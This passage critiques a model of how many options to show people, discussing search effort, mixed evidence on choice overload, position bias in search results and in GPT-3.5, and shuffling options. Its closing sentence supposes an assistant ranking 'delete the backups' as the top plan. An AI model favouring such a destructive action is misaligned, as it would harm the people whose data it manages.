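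Dong and colleagues measure the effort of searching a list by the logarithm of its length, so going from 10 products to 20 adds no more effort than going from one to two. That may be reasonable for a list of headphones, which people can skim. It is less plausible for detailed plans, where reading 20 takes about twice as long as reading 10.

Their model also assumes that people find the best item on the list. Dong and colleagues cite Iyengar and Lepper (2000) for the concern that large sets overload people and worsen their decisions. In Iyengar and Lepper's best-known experiment, shoppers who saw 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than those who saw six. But when Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined the results of 50 experiments on choice overload, the average effect was close to zero. Overload seems to depend on the situation, and the jam experiment is weak evidence about how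 people choose between medical treatments. Even a short list may not help, as with the physicians in the sepsis experiment.

The order of a list can matter as much as its length. Joachims and colleagues (2005) swapped the top two results of a search engine and found that people still clicked more often on whichever came first. Language models can also favour certain positions, as GPT-3.5 did with KnowNo's options, which is one reason to shuffle the options. Shuffling a list shown to people loses any useful information in the order, but it helps when the ranking is wrong. If an assistant lists "delete the backups" first because that plan scores highest, shuffling at least removes the advantage of being listed first.
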